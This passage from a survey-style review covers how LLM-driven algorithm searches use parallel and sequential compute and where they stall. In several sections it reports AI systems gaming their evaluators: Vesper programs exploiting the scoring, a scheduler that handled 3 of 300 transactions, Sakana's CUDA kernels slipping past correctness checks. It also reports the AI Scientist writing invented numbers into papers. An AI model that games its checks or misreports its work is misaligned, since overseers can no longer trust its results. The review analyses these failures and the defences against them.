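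*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports that four agents used up a fixed token budget 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one agent would have. The paper estimates the time for one agent by adding up the working times of the four. This ratio measures how well the agents shared the work, which is the N·t/w part of the bound, but not how much sooner they reached a given score.

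Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users recommends starting with ten programs in progress at once. With only one, every program can build on the result before it, which suits fine-tuning a known approach. With 13 to 30, most programs start without seeing each other's results, which suits problems where a search easily gets stuck. More than 30 overload the model service. The guide also advises running more programs at once when a test takes over five minutes, to keep the machines busy, and fewer when it takes under ten seconds. This advice comes without published measurements. Busy machines complete more tests, but the chain of improvements still takes d·t hours.

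### Several runs or one long run

A group can also run separate searches on its parallel machines and keep the best result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, examined the tradeoff between more runs and longer runs when the total number of programs is fixed. As in their comparison by tokens, they ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times per task, with 200 programs in each run.

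These logs were enough to estimate the result of any smaller budget. For k runs that stop after t programs, the researchers averaged the best score over every possible choice of k runs from the 40. With k = 4, for example, the top run appears in a tenth of the choices, so its score has a weight of 10% in the average. The table shows the best way to divide about 800 programs, a tenth of the full budget.

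| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 runs of 196 | 36 runs of 22 | 7 runs of 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 runs of 134 | 5 runs of 162 | 7 runs of 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 runs of 198 | 13 runs of 60 | 19 runs of 40 |

Separate runs can execute in parallel, so 36 runs of 22 programs would finish in about a ninth of the time that four runs of 196 take. If the scores are similar, many short runs are the better choice when time is limited.

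Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. On PRISM, OpenEvolve's expected score was 26.240 with one full run and 26.256 with forty, so four long runs would have scored within 0.1% of the best split. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve probably did better with short runs because the evaluator was faulty. Two of its 40 runs used the exploit that schedules only 3 of 300 transactions. Once that program has appeared, the expected score rises with more runs but not with longer ones.

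The number of runs also changed which system came first on two of the five tasks.

| Task (higher is better) | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloudcast | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 1 | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.04 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 40 | 3.52 | 3.39 | 3.50 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX had the lowest average score but the highest single score. Its score rose by 0.63 from one run to the best of forty, while AdaEvolve's rose by 0.09. The bell-curve formula predicts a large gain like this for a system whose runs vary a lot. Comparing systems on one run each may therefore identify the wrong one for a group that can do forty runs.

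But the ranking at forty runs is uncertain too, because each system's score comes from its single best run, so one lucky run could have put EvoX first. Oved and colleagues also note that nobody can yet predict the best split for a new task without trying many combinations.

### Experiments before each test

More sequential work can also go into each candidate. OpenEvolve's model writes a program in one reply, but an agent can test and revise its program before submitting it. If the agent works for an hour before each two-hour test, a chain of 15 tests takes 45 hours instead of 30. The extra work is worthwhile if better candidates shorten the chain or if far fewer tests fail.

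Ishibashi and colleagues at NEC tested this with a system called Vesper. They gave Vesper and OpenEvolve 40 million tokens each to pack 26 circles into a square.

| System and model | Programs | Tokens per program | Cost | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 90,000 | $391 | 2.63599 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 370,000 | $42 | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | $245 | 2.541 |
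| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | $27 | 2.481 |

With the larger model, Vesper matched AlphaEvolve's packing using about 3.9 million tokens, which cost $38. When allowed to spend as much money as Vesper, OpenEvolve tested 4,239 programs and reached 2.502. However, that run used the ordinary GPT-5.2, which had done worse with OpenEvolve than GPT-5.2-Codex had, so the two runs differed in model as well as system.

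Agents beat this set-up of OpenEvolve, but the comparison doesn't show that a few expensive candidates generally beat many cheap ones. It covers one task, with two runs per set-up, and the OpenEvolve baseline was weak, since its best packing was no better than the simple grid. In Oved and colleagues' runs, OpenEvolve averaged 2.547 after only 200 programs from a smaller model, and its best run reached 2.623. Gideoni's conditioned sampling, which also generates each program in one reply, reached 2.6359 for $20.

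Agents also found more ways to cheat. Without a check for exploits, some of Vesper's programs scored above ten billion, and the researchers had to discard every score over 3. A second agent, added to inspect the programs, rejected 8% to 17% of those from GPT-5.2-Codex and none from the smaller model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

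### A comparison with the experiments switched off

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contains the fairest test of private experiments. Its system has three islands, each run by one agent that remembers the whole search. Between submissions, each agent may write and run up to ten test scripts, but it can't see the evaluator or the hidden test cases. The No-analysis version is identical except that its agents can't run these experiments.

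The first task was online bin packing, which FunSearch had also worked on. The second was to choose which waiting job each free machine in a simulated factory should do next, to finish jobs with as little delay as possible. Each method had five runs with each of three inexpensive models. AgenticEvolve and No-analysis tested 90 programs per run, and OpenEvolve tested up to 180. The table shows the bin packing results as the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, with the cost per run in brackets.

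| Model | AgenticEvolve | No-analysis | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% ($1.08) | 5.5% ($0.42) | 5.7% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% ($4.48) | 6.3% ($0.56) | 5.5% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% ($3.69) | 6.0% ($0.34) | 6.1% ($1.10) |

AgenticEvolve also had the best average on the factory task with every model. Its advantage held on new test cases. On the OR1 set, its rules used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule.

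One agent used its experiments to design its first submission. The items in this task have sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. The agent generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps smaller than 20, which no item can fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that will end up wasted in a bin that now has L units free. When L is below 20, U(L) equals L. When L is above 20, U(L) is only about 7 to 11, because later items will probably fill most of the space.

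The new rule puts an item of size s in the bin with the highest U(L) − U(L − s), where it adds the least expected waste. Suppose an item of size 60 could go into a bin with 75 units free or one with 100. Best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 15, too small for any item. Under the new rule, the first bin scores about 9 − 15 = −6 and the second about 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes into the second. The agent submitted this rule after ten experiments, and the excess on the hidden cases fell from 6.6% to 5.4% in a single step.

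In five of the six combinations of task and model, AgenticEvolve needed at most 20 official tests to match OpenEvolve's final result. That count excludes private experiments, which could number up to ten per submission. Whether this saves time depends on how long each official test takes. If a test takes two hours and three run at once, 180 tests take 120 hours and 20 take about 14. If a test takes a second, the agent's own work probably takes far longer than the tests it avoids.

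At equal cost, the results were mixed. AgenticEvolve beat OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen, matching OpenEvolve's final quality for $0.08 to $0.19 instead of $0.64 to $3.06. With GLM, the two were about level on bin packing, and AgenticEvolve was slightly ahead on the factory task. AgenticEvolve also beat No-analysis on bin packing, but it fell behind at first on the factory task because No-analysis found cheap improvements while the other agents were still experimenting.

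A full AgenticEvolve run cost between 2.6 and 13 times as much as a No-analysis run, so a fair comparison is with the best of several No-analysis runs. With Qwen on bin packing, ten No-analysis runs cost about as much as one full run. No-analysis results averaged 5.98% with a standard deviation of 0.24. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the expected best of ten is 5.98 − 1.54 × 0.24, or about 5.6%, still far behind the full run's 3.7%. By the same estimate, repeated No-analysis runs would beat the full run in only one of the six combinations, the factory task with GLM. The estimate is uncertain because each standard deviation comes from only five runs, but most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from spending more.

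Private experiments helped even more when the agents could see the data. Peng and colleagues asked several systems to recover twelve scientific equations from measurements. AgenticEvolve found the correct structure for eleven, while No-analysis found it for six at almost twice the cost. One equation contained a wave whose frequency the evaluator's fitting routine couldn't find. AgenticEvolve's agents scanned possible frequencies themselves, and two of the three submitted the right equation on their first attempt. In No-analysis, an agent searched for the frequency by submitting repeatedly and needed 107 submissions. However, each system had only one run per equation. An agent with the data can also do the evaluator's work privately, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of total effort here.

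### Seven days on one program

NVIDIA's *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes sequential work much further. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 spent seven days improving a single program, which computes attention, the central operation in most language models, on NVIDIA's B200 chips. The agent could study existing programs, measure where its own program lost time, and go back to any earlier version. A supervising process redirected it when it got stuck.

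The agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions, about one every four hours. The final program was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source program. In some settings the differences were within measurement error. Long stretches of little change separated the five largest gains. Adapting the result to a related form of attention took the agent another 30 minutes.

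Chen and colleagues note that experts spent months on the two existing programs. Comparing the seven days AVO's agent took with those months overstates the time saved, because the experts spent part of that time inventing methods that the agent could learn from FlashAttention-4's source code.

A separate test, unlike the main result, compares AVO with other search methods. It used three related tasks, with one H100 chip and about 11 hours per task. AVO's programs were about 31% faster than those of K-Search, the best of three evolutionary systems. The researchers matched wall-clock time but not spending on models. They credit the gain to using an agent for each change, but AVO also had its supervisor. Without the supervisor, AVO's program for one task took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4.

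Letting parallel agents share programs also improved AVO's results without lengthening the search. Chen and colleagues ran eight agents for 32 hours in two set-ups on the same hardware. In one, the agents worked separately, and in the other, they could see each other's programs every four hours. The best program from the sharing agents was 4% to 13% faster on the three tasks than the best from the separate agents. The researchers describe this test as preliminary.

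### Letting the agent plan the search

In Vesper, fixed rules determine which earlier program an agent starts from. AgentDiscover lets the agent make that choice too. The agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, writes its own tools, runs experiments and decides which idea to pursue. When it gets stuck, or when rereading its long history becomes too expensive, it records what it has learned and stops. A new agent then starts fresh from the database.

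Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with four other systems on a programming test from Anthropic, in which a program must finish in as few processor cycles as possible. All five used Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator. For $25, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles, and the best of the others reached 1,225. For $100, the figures were 960 and 1,098. The comparison is reasonably fair because the model and spending were equal, although it reports one run for each system.

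A second comparison covered eleven mathematical and computing tasks, with at most 100 submitted programs per run. AgentDiscover came first on seven and tied for first on four. The limit favours systems that can test programs without submitting them. An agent that tries twenty variants and submits the best uses one of its 100 submissions, while OpenEvolve would use twenty. The closest rival was CORAL, which also has agents run the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated nine of their comparisons, and AgentDiscover had the better average on all nine, so its lead is unlikely to be due to luck.

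### A chain of hypotheses against fresh starts

A long chain of work can also be a poor use of resources. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that follows the scientific method. In each round it states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes a program, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. When progress stops, a second agent proposes a different way of looking at the problem. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins attach to.

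The resulting program, DALE, did better than STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast. Smith scored each program by how often it ranked a real binding sequence above a scrambled one, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 132 proteins, DALE averaged 0.842 and STREME averaged 0.803.

Smith's search took about 2,100 model calls, which the paper compares with the 2,000,000 programs of one FunSearch run as a sign of efficiency. The comparison isn't fair, because the two systems worked on different problems with different models, and each of Smith's calls started a whole agent session that used 106,000 tokens on average. Smith's total of 229 million tokens, divided among two million programs, would be about 115 tokens each, roughly enough for a short function. The difference in total computation is therefore probably much smaller than the difference in calls.

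FunSearch finished faster, in an estimated two days of wall-clock time. Smith's search took 26 days of active running because each round needed the result of the one before. Half of those days went to a first phase that stalled, partly because its artificial test data didn't reflect real performance.

Smith then ran a preregistered test of which parts of the method had helped. Smith ran ten versions of the agent ten times each, testing 15 programs per run. For comparison, Smith had fresh agents each write one program without seeing any earlier attempt, and calculated the expected best of 15 such programs.

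| Method | Score after 15 programs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 111 million |
| Best of 15 fresh agents | 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Minimal prompt with only the last attempt | 0.890 | – |

The full method did worse than the fresh agents and used more than seven times as many tokens, most of them to reread its own records. But building on earlier work helped when the agent saw only the problem, the rules, a starting program and its last attempt.

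This doesn't contradict the results for AgenticEvolve. Each fresh agent used about a million tokens and could test its program before submitting it, so both kinds of agent did plenty of work on each candidate. The comparison is between agents that build on a long record and agents that start afresh.

The minimal prompt's lead also disappeared on realistic data. The earlier scores came from a small test set of 15 proteins. When Smith rescored the saved programs on 53 others, the best program from the full method scored 0.877, the best from the fresh agents 0.876 and the best from the minimal prompt 0.874. The fresh agents could all have run at the same time, while the other two methods had to finish each test before starting the next.

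## What logs and user studies show about where searches stall

A log of every program in a run can show how much of the work contributed to the final score.

### The logs of 121 runs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of such logs from OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA. In GEPA, the model writes down lessons from earlier attempts to guide its next edits. The researchers ran the four systems with five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench. The 121 runs, of 100 iterations each, produced 10,672 different programs.

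The logs include every program, prompt and score, so the researchers could also run experiments on them:

- A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, such as changing a constant, fixing a bug or replacing a core part of the method.
- A script compared each added line with the lines that earlier edits in the same line of descent had deleted.
- For 36 programs that had set a new best score, the researchers sent the original prompt to a model ten more times.
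- For 36 programs from the middle of runs, they left the method alone and tuned only the constants.

The best program in a run was a median of six edits from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the programming problems. About 95 of the 100 programs in a typical run were therefore not ancestors of the best one. Some of them may still have helped, because these systems also show the model other programs as inspiration. The median run produced its best program three-quarters of the way through on the mathematical problems and about halfway through on the programming problems.

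Such short chains leave room for parallel work. The lower bound on search time implies that a run of 100 tests with a chain of six improvements can use up to about 17 machines and could in principle finish in the time of six tests. A real run would take longer because nobody knows in advance which programs are worth building on.

### Which edits raised the score

Changing constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed a software library, 1.6 times as high for edits that made the same calculation faster, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the method.

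The figure for libraries is weak evidence because it rests on 104 edits, and library changes were the one category where the model's labels failed to match a researcher's. The main example is also misleading. In a run on the "low peak" problem, the score jumped after an edit added two libraries for gradient-based optimisation. But the previous program was a three-line file with a note asking for the original program to be pasted in, so almost any working program would have scored higher.

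Changing constants wasn't useless either. These edits were about 1.3 times as common among new best programs as among all edits.

### Deleted lines that come back

In the median run, about 30% of added lines of code had appeared earlier in the program's ancestry and been deleted. Half of these lines returned within about five iterations. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, an edit changed the program's cooling rate, which controls how quickly its search settles down, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A later edit restored the old line, which then disappeared and returned once more, all within about 14 iterations.

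The share of returning lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of that rise is expected, because the list of deleted lines only grows.

The 30% figure doesn't measure wasted work, since restoring a line after a failed change is sensible. Pelleriti and colleagues explain in an appendix that the figure also includes changes to comments and spacing, and lines that differ from a deleted one only in their numbers, which can mean the system was trying a new value for a constant. However, the count misses old ideas that the model rewrites in new code.

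Whether a model returns edits or whole programs may affect how often it changes only numbers. On one programming problem, number-only changes made up 20% of the changed lines when DeepSeek's reasoning model returned edits and 2% when it returned whole programs.

### Replaying the breakthroughs

Resending the original prompts almost always produced a program that ran, though it was almost never identical to the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues take this as a sign that the same prompt can broadly reproduce the gain.

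That conclusion seems too strong, because the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. For 26 circles, 76% of the best sum is about 2.0, far below the 2.54 of a simple grid. A median replay could easily be worse than the program it was meant to improve. The result fits better with breakthroughs being partly luck. If so, it makes sense to send a promising prompt many times in parallel.

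### Tuning one program from the middle of a run

The tuning experiment tested how much of the later progress needed a language model. One model call picked out the constants worth changing (a median of six per program) and suggested a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, then tried 24 combinations.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of 15 mathematical programs compared with the final results of the runs they came from, 13 matched or beat those results after tuning. In the most extreme case, a Heilbronn run had finished at 0.521, and tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

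This suggests that such searches could be cheaper if the language model looked for new methods and an ordinary optimiser set the constants. Programs in the mathematical runs also had more constants to tune as the search went on. The median final program had 1.7 times as many constants as the starting program but only 1.33 times as many lines.

Some of the gain may come from extra computation. The ranges allowed up to five times as many iterations and ten times as many restarts, so a tuned program could search longer within the evaluator's time limit.

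### Better public scores, worse hidden scores

ALE-Bench problems have public tests, which the systems used during the search, and private tests, which decided the original contests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. The table compares the final programs with the starting ones.

| System | Problems scored | Better on private tests | Worse on private tests |
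|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the nine cases that got worse, the public score had gone up, which is a sign of overfitting. According to the paper's text, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Many of the losses were tiny. EvoX lost 1, 3 and 45 points on the contest's rating scale. But three losses were between 489 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

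The study's main limit is that its runs lasted only 100 iterations. An AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, and its matrix multiplication method needed 15 successive changes. The short runs can't show whether longer searches build longer chains of changes. Many of the mathematical runs were probably still improving when they stopped, since half of them found their best program in the last quarter of the run. So tuning matched the results of short searches, but might not match those of longer ones.

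### The people who specify the search

A log starts when a search does, so it leaves out the work of deciding what to search for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* covers that work. Google DeepMind's team first spent nine months developing a new interface for AlphaEvolve with the company's mathematicians and machine-learning researchers. Then 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used it on their own research problems for three months. The team interviewed them, read their messages in a shared channel and logged their experiments, which numbered more than 2,300.

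In the first phase, experts with direct access to AlphaEvolve's developers needed many months to learn which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. For the touching spheres, for example, they learned to ask for a program that searches for an arrangement instead of asking for the arrangement itself. The team put such lessons into an assistant that drafts the problem description, starting program and evaluator from a short request.

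The assistant made starting easier, but one attempt was rarely enough. The 11 mathematicians averaged about 210 experiments each, many of them corrected versions of earlier ones. On one problem, a participant began with a series of short runs and only later moved to runs of several days.

For example, in one conversation a participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found the easy solutions and then made no progress, because a score based on the number of planes gave no credit for nearly solving the problem with one fewer. The participant suggested rewarding sets of planes that cut most of the edges, but worried that cutting 99% of them was a very different problem from cutting them all. They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score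 better.

Exploits were common too. One program exploited the evaluator by defining a new kind of list and changing what its length meant. The interface included a second AI that checked for known loopholes before a run. Users found this helpful, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. One mathematician noticed that runs that seemed to be going well were often exploiting the evaluator.

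The participants also said the system sped up their work. Some rarely wrote code, and one said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write it themselves. Several published papers on what they found. The system let them test ideas sooner, though the ideas then needed many revisions.

The study didn't measure how long each problem took or include a group working without AlphaEvolve, so it can't be used to calculate a speedup. AlphaEvolve's developers studied their own tool, and the participants had expert support and no strict limits on computing. Mathematicians without that support would probably need more time.

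### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-documented public failure of an evaluator began on 20 February 2025, when Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system takes operations such as matrix multiplication, written in the standard machine-learning library PyTorch, and translates them into kernels, which are small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics chips. It then evolves faster versions, showing a language model up to five earlier kernels in order of speed.

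*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system of the same name on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. On 186 of them, the system's best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's own version, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. But the announcement emphasized much larger speedups, of 10 to 100 times on common operations.

Outsiders found the problem within days. One user measured a kernel running three times slower than the original, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle error in the code. Another user found that a memory flaw in the test code let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401*.

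Sakana AI confirmed the flaw, apologised and promised a revision. In a statement printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company also admitted that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Chief executive David Ha told Nikkei Asia that the gain was closer to 10% to 100% in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's summary of the interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

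The team had checked its top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the tests. But it had kept all 250 tasks so that others could compare results, even though METR had already removed flawed ones from its own version.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. When they excluded the flawed tasks, nearly 90 of the 200 by their lists, the average fell to 1.49 times. Because the system had changed, this isn't a corrected version of the February figure, but the drop shows how much flawed tasks can raise the average.

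The memory flaw let wrong answers through, but a correct kernel's speedup could also be misleading. One kernel multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as the PyTorch program it was compared with. A diagonal matrix has only zeros off its diagonal, so the multiplication just scales each row by one number. The kernel used this shortcut, and the PyTorch program didn't.

Another kernel was 124 times as fast because its task needed almost no computation. The task was a long calculation followed by softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list had only one number, so its share was always 1, whatever the calculation produced. The kernel therefore just outputs 1. Its code still contains the long calculation but never uses the result, so the compiler can presumably skip it.

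### Why a large search finds the flaws

Suppose one kernel in 1,000 exploits the evaluator and appears to be 50 times as fast as the baseline, while the others are about 1.5 times as fast. A kernel picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit. The fastest of 100 has about a 10% chance, and the fastest of 1,000 has a 63% chance, because any exploit in the sample will appear fastest.

Sakana AI's February archive has about 30,600 kernels, or roughly 120 per task. At this hypothetical rate of exploits, the fastest kernel would be an exploit in about 29 of the 250 tasks. The average speedup would be about 7 times, while the median would stay at 1.5 times. Evolution can then spread the exploit, as it did with the transaction schedules.

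Exploitable scoring flaws are common in agent benchmarks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models, given only the task description, could exploit the scoring of 323 (16%).

### Checks that help

The most efficient way to check for exploits is to review the highest-scoring candidates first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language (2026)* applied this method to Sakana AI's archive. For each of 59 problems, a reviewing program examined the fastest kernel that had passed the tests. If that kernel exploited the task, the program rejected it and examined the next fastest, continuing until it found an acceptable one. This takes far less work than reviewing every candidate, and exploits are most likely to be among the fastest kernels.

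Another approach is to find and fix flaws in the evaluator before the search exploits them. Zhong and colleagues repeatedly have one AI look for exploits and another repair the evaluator. This can uncover flaws that nobody has listed, but only those the first AI can detect.

After the February failure, Sakana AI's team built a new test set that runs each kernel with different inputs and starting values and measures its speed in several ways. Testing with varied inputs also showed that some kernels for simple operations were fast only on the input sizes used during the search, while kernels for a more complex image-recognition block kept their speed advantage on new sizes.

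The team also had language models screen kernels before testing. On sets of 30 kernels, the screeners were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. For the operations used to run a network, screening raised the share of hardware-tested kernels that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85%. This saves testing time, but the screeners make too many errors to replace the tests.

### Four causes of stalling

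These studies and the earlier comparisons point to four causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | Typical sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | Edits return to old lines and constants | An ordinary optimiser for constants, a record of failed ideas |
| Fixed search space | Different methods stop at the same score | A new problem definition or starting program |
| Weak evaluator | The score rises but fails on new tests | Hidden tests, review of the winners |
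| Human specification | People keep stopping and redefining runs | Short trial runs, partial credit in the score |

A flat score can also mean that the search has found the best possible solution. None of these studies measures how common each cause is, and several can affect a single run.

Separate parallel runs can waste machine time by repeating one another's mistakes. In a 2026 contest for writing CUDA kernels, a University of Washington team saw its agent pursue dead ends involving memory access and the order of additions. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (UW SyFI, 2026), the team suggests storing such lessons in a library so that later searches can avoid them.

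Adding machines doesn't help when the search space is fixed, as with the original definition of the uncertainty inequality. When the evaluator is weak, adding machines does harm because the search finds exploits sooner. The stall is also hard to notice, since the score keeps rising after real progress has stopped.

A faster search doesn't shorten the time people spend on specification. By Amdahl's law, if a project has eight days of search runs with five days of revision between them, making the search ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 2.2 times as fast.

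## AI-scientist pipelines and the papers they produced

AlphaEvolve starts searching only after a person has chosen a problem and written an evaluator. An AI-scientist pipeline also chooses the question and writes up the answer, so a language model, a human reviewer or a laboratory has to judge the result.

### From a template to a paper

The first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, as Lu, Lu and colleagues described it in *The AI Scientist* (2024), carries out small machine-learning experiments. The user supplies a template, which contains working code for a simple experiment, a plotting script and the outline of a paper. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The user also adds one or two example ideas. The system then takes six steps:

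1. A language model proposes a research idea and a plan for testing it, and rates how interesting, new and feasible the idea is. It sees its earlier ideas and can vary them.
2. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
3. Aider, a coding assistant, changes the template to carry out the plan. If the code crashes or runs too long, Aider gets the error message and can try again up to four times.
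4. After each experiment, Aider takes notes on the result and plans the next one. It can do this up to five times before it draws the figures.
5. Aider writes the paper section by section from the notes. The system searches for references in up to 20 rounds and edits the draft.
6. A separate language-model reviewer scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The reviews can guide the next round of ideas, so that each paper builds on earlier ones, but Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas first so that they could process them in parallel. The average review score didn't fall. The 2024 results therefore come almost entirely from running many small projects side by side, about fifty per run, with at most five experiments in a row in each.

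### What fifty ideas produced

One template covered diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Its data were simple two-dimensional shapes, including a dinosaur. Lu and colleagues ran the template with four language models.

| Model | Ideas | Judged new | Experiments completed | Papers | Average score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.8 | $250 |
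| GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.7 | $300 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.3 | $10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.3 | $120 |

The automated reviewer gave these scores on the scale used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers give accepted papers there an average of about 6. The best paper in these four runs scored 6.0.

Each finished paper cost about $7 with Claude and $19 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed on most of its ideas. Lu and colleagues put the overall cost at $10 to $15 per paper. A run of about fifty ideas took 12 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so one machine could produce several hundred papers a week.

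Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the better papers, which proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. The code ran, the results mostly improved, and the numbers in the main table matched the logs. However, because of a coding error, the detail branch never received the intended enlarged input. The paper also named the wrong graphics chip and described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

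The researchers suspected that the method worked for a different reason than the one the paper gave. The automated reviewer rejected the paper with a score of 5 but only partly identified the coding error, which took people who knew the field to find.

### A reviewer for fifty cents

An automated review costs between 25 and 50 cents. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones) was 65%, compared with 66% for people and 50% for guessing.

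The human figure comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted, so matching human reviewers is a fairly low standard.

The automated reviewer also accepted 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% in the human experiment. If a pipeline wrote 1,000 papers and 50 deserved acceptance, a reviewer with the error rates from this test would accept about 30 of those 50 and 295 of the other 950. Only 9% of the accepted papers would deserve acceptance, little better than the 5% among all 1,000. This assumes that the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on AI-written papers as on human-written ones.

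### An outside test of version 1

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system on a topic they chose, reducing the energy use of recommender systems. A third-year computer science student wrote the template, a program that predicts film ratings. Using GPT-4o, the AI Scientist worked on two ideas from the researchers and ten of its own.

The novelty check labelled all 12 ideas as new. Several were well known, including training on small batches of data and adjusting the learning rate during training. One idea, e-fold cross-validation, was the researchers' own, and Semantic Scholar already listed papers that used that exact name. Beel and colleagues think the check failed because it matched keywords rather than analysing the papers' content.

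Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers with a median of five references. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had layout or structural faults, such as missing figures or a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here".

The e-fold experiment shows how a program can run without errors and still give a worthless result. Cross-validation tests a model on several splits of the data, and the e-fold version is meant to save energy by using fewer splits. The AI Scientist planned to compare two, three, four and five splits, but its code always used two and didn't rerun the standard method. The paper then reported that e-fold performed better, which is impossible because the method can only reduce computation.

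The failure rate in Beel's test was not unusually high for GPT-4o, which completed experiments for seven of 12 ideas (58%) there and for 17 of the 41 ideas it judged new (41%) in Lu's diffusion run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 38 of 49 (78%) in Lu's run, so a better model would probably have completed more of Beel's experiments, but that would not have fixed the faulty comparisons.

The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine, including four of the accepted ones. This fits Lu's own data, in which GPT-4o's direct verdicts rejected 76% of accepted papers. Lu's team got the 65% balanced accuracy by ignoring those verdicts and accepting every paper with a score of at least 6.

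### How much time did it save?

Beel and colleagues also estimated the speed-up. The seven papers cost $42 in model calls and took 25 hours of human work, or about 3.5 hours each. Beel's team guessed that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a paper of similar quality and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. They concluded that the AI Scientist was roughly 3 to 11 times as fast.

Nobody timed a person doing the same task, so the range depends on a guess at how long that would take. The 25 hours also leave out five hours of installation, which would lower the speed-up to between 2.3 and 9 times. Counting only the three papers without wrong numbers, the human work comes to more than eight hours per paper. An experienced researcher who could produce a paper without such errors in 10 to 20 hours would take only 1.2 to 2.4 times as long.

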